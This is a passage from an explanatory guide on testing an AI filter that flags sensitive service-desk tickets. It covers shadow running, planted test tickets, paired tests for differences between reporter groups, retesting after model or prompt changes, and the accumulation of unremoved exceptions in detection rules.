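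Shadow running is the desk's last chance to compare the model with a human decision on every ticket, because people will later decide only some tickets. A second person should look at each ticket on which the model and the first person disagree. Three weeks would give the example desk about 70 sensitive tickets, enough to distinguish 90% recall from 70%, but not reliably from 95%. Live tests are rare in research. Of the 87 core studies on security alerts that Ndichu and colleagues surveyed, only nine used real alert data or a working deployment.

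Pinterest ran its model in shadow mode for three weeks before letting it act. Afterwards, the share of difficult posts that passed without review rose from 20% to 42%, and the estimated miss rate fell slightly. Reviewers became 26% more productive, costs fell by 16%, and results arrived the same day instead of the next. A careful launch can therefore still produce large savings, although a missed bad post usually does less harm than a lost misconduct complaint.

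The test for limited action is demanding because the handover threshold is 0.125%, which equals 3/2,400. For a class with 600 closures a month, the desk would have to check every closure for four months, saving little time until then. It could shorten this period by counting tickets of that class that people had already read during shadow running.

### Planted test tickets

Real sensitive tickets are rare, so a desk can write test ones and submit them through the ordinary form. The desk knows the right answer for each in advance, so it can spot a miss at once. If it plants 60 sensitive tickets and the filter catches all of them, the filter probably misses fewer than 5% of tickets like these. Getting the same assurance from random checks of closures would take several thousand tickets.

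Invented test tickets can be easier to catch than real ones, because someone who sets out to write a misconduct complaint tends to write an obvious one. The desk can make the tests more realistic by rewording real cases with invented details and including the versions that earlier checks missed. Elena's ticket might leave out Mark's name and say only "he knows things he shouldn't", while Ruth's might ask for "something that reads my emails to me".

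Planted tickets need invented reporters and test accounts so that a reset or closure affects nobody. Only the testers should hold the list, and they should remove the planted tickets from training data and statistics afterwards. Staff should know that these tests happen, but not when. People who respond to threats to someone's safety should also know how to check at once whether a ticket is real, because a false emergency could delay help for someone else.

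A tester can use the same tickets to check the whole route, including whether an email quoted the complaint, whether the search index returns it and how soon someone opened the ticket. At a review gate, the tester can also measure the share of sensitive tickets that reviewers recognise. The handover calculation used an assumed value for this share.

### Differences between groups of reporters

An average miss rate can hide poor performance for one group. Suppose 80 of 100 sensitive tickets are in fluent English, and the filter catches 76 of them. The other 20 come from people writing in a second language, and the filter catches 14. It misses 10% of sensitive tickets overall, but 5% in the first group and 30% in the second.

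People who are less fluent in a language, or less confident in dealing with their employer, may describe serious problems more blandly, and a model could then miss more of their tickets. Liu and colleagues report TickIt's recall only for all test tickets together, so their results could not reveal such a gap. A desk should measure whether its model misses more of these tickets before assuming that it is fair or biased.

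One month of real tickets is too little for that. With 14 of 20 caught, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%. Pairs of planted tickets give a clearer answer. The desk writes each complaint twice with the same facts, once in fluent English and once as a second-language speaker might write it. Suppose it plants 60 pairs:

| Result | Pairs |
|---|---|
| The filter flags both versions | 45 |
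| It flags only the fluent version | 11 |
| It flags only the second-language version | 2 |
| It flags neither | 2 |

Only the 13 pairs with different results show whether the wording matters. If wording made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 2 would occur about 2% of the time, so the filter very probably treats the two styles differently. The desk could translate or rephrase tickets before the check, or lower the threshold for short and unclear ones.

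The same method works for other languages, for polite and angry versions, and for messages written on a phone. It also avoids recording where real reporters come from, which is the kind of data the desk should minimise.

The desk should also calculate a separate miss rate for each class of ticket. A filter that catches 95% of health-related tickets but only 40% of complaints about administrators may still have good overall recall, because there are so few of these complaints. The desk can compare audit results directly for contractors, night staff and other groups it can identify from its ordinary records, though it may need a year of results.

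### Testing again after a change

A test result applies only to the system tested. When the desk changes the model, earlier clean checks no longer count towards the 2,400, and the desk should repeat replay and shadow running with the new model. Similarly, Pinterest replaces a model with a retrained one only if the new model does better on unseen data and passes a shadow test, and the company can return to the earlier version.

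Small changes to a prompt can also change a model's decisions. In another experiment by Ezaki and colleagues, models chose whether to take part in a group task. GPT-6 Sol took part 93% of the time when a prompt field was called "agent_id", but 54% of the time when the same values appeared under "record_id". Sorting tickets is a different task, but the result is a good reason to repeat the tests after renaming a field on the intake form.

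The desk should test the system after a reorganisation, even if the software has not changed. If Mark moves from the mail team to the network team, the conflict rule depends on someone updating the list of queue members. A planted complaint about him would show whether that happened. A supplier may also update a hosted model without the desk's involvement, so the desk should run a short set of planted tickets every week. Some of them should be new each time, because developers who keep adjusting a system to the same tests eventually make it good at only those tests.

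### Exceptions that nobody withdraws

Desks also change their systems by adding exceptions. Suppose the filter keeps flagging canteen notices because they contain the word "sick", and someone sets it to ignore every ticket from the facilities department. This stops the false alarms, but the filter will no longer flag a cleaner's report of harassment.

Security teams have silenced some alerts automatically for years. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and U, 2026) tracked how these exceptions changed in SigmaHQ, a public collection of rules that detect suspicious activity on computers. When a rule raises too many false alarms, a maintainer adds an exclusion, which stops the rule from raising an alert in a particular case. Over nine years and 8,234 revisions, maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times, a ratio of 5.4 to 1. Of the 559 rules whose exclusions changed,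 86% ended up narrower than they began.

The researchers estimate that 86.7% of exclusions were still in force after three years. The share was not measurably different for exclusions on rules that were the only ones in the collection to cover a particular method of attack, and 63 of those 71 exclusions were still in place at the end of the study.

Dhananjeyan and U suggest that people review a rule when it raises an alert, and an exclusion prevents the alerts that would prompt a review. This explanation fits the data, but they did not measure it. One rule detects programs that tamper with backup copies, as ransomware does. Its maintainer excluded everything in the "Program Files" folder and left a comment asking users to replace the folder with the exact programs they needed. The exclusion had not changed in three and a half years.

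An old exclusion can still be correct, and the study cannot show which ones were mistakes. SigmaHQ is a shared collection, so a single company might maintain its own rules better. The program that identified new exclusions was right in about 83% of the cases that one of the researchers could judge by hand. These limits affect the exact figures more than the direction of the result, because exclusions were added far more often than they were withdrawn.

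A service desk would probably be worse at noticing a harmful exception, because a reporter whose complaint the exception hides may never write again. Each exception should have a named owner, a written reason and an expiry date, for example after 90 days. If the owner does nothing, the exception should lapse and the protection should return. The worst result of a lapse is a few more false alarms, which someone will notice.

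Before renewing an exception, the owner should read a sample of the tickets it let through. Dhananjeyan and U recommend starting with exclusions that are broad and easy for an attacker to satisfy. On a service desk, those would include any exception based on wording, because an impostor can choose the words. An exception for one automated canteen notice, recognised by its sending account, is much safer than one for a whole department.
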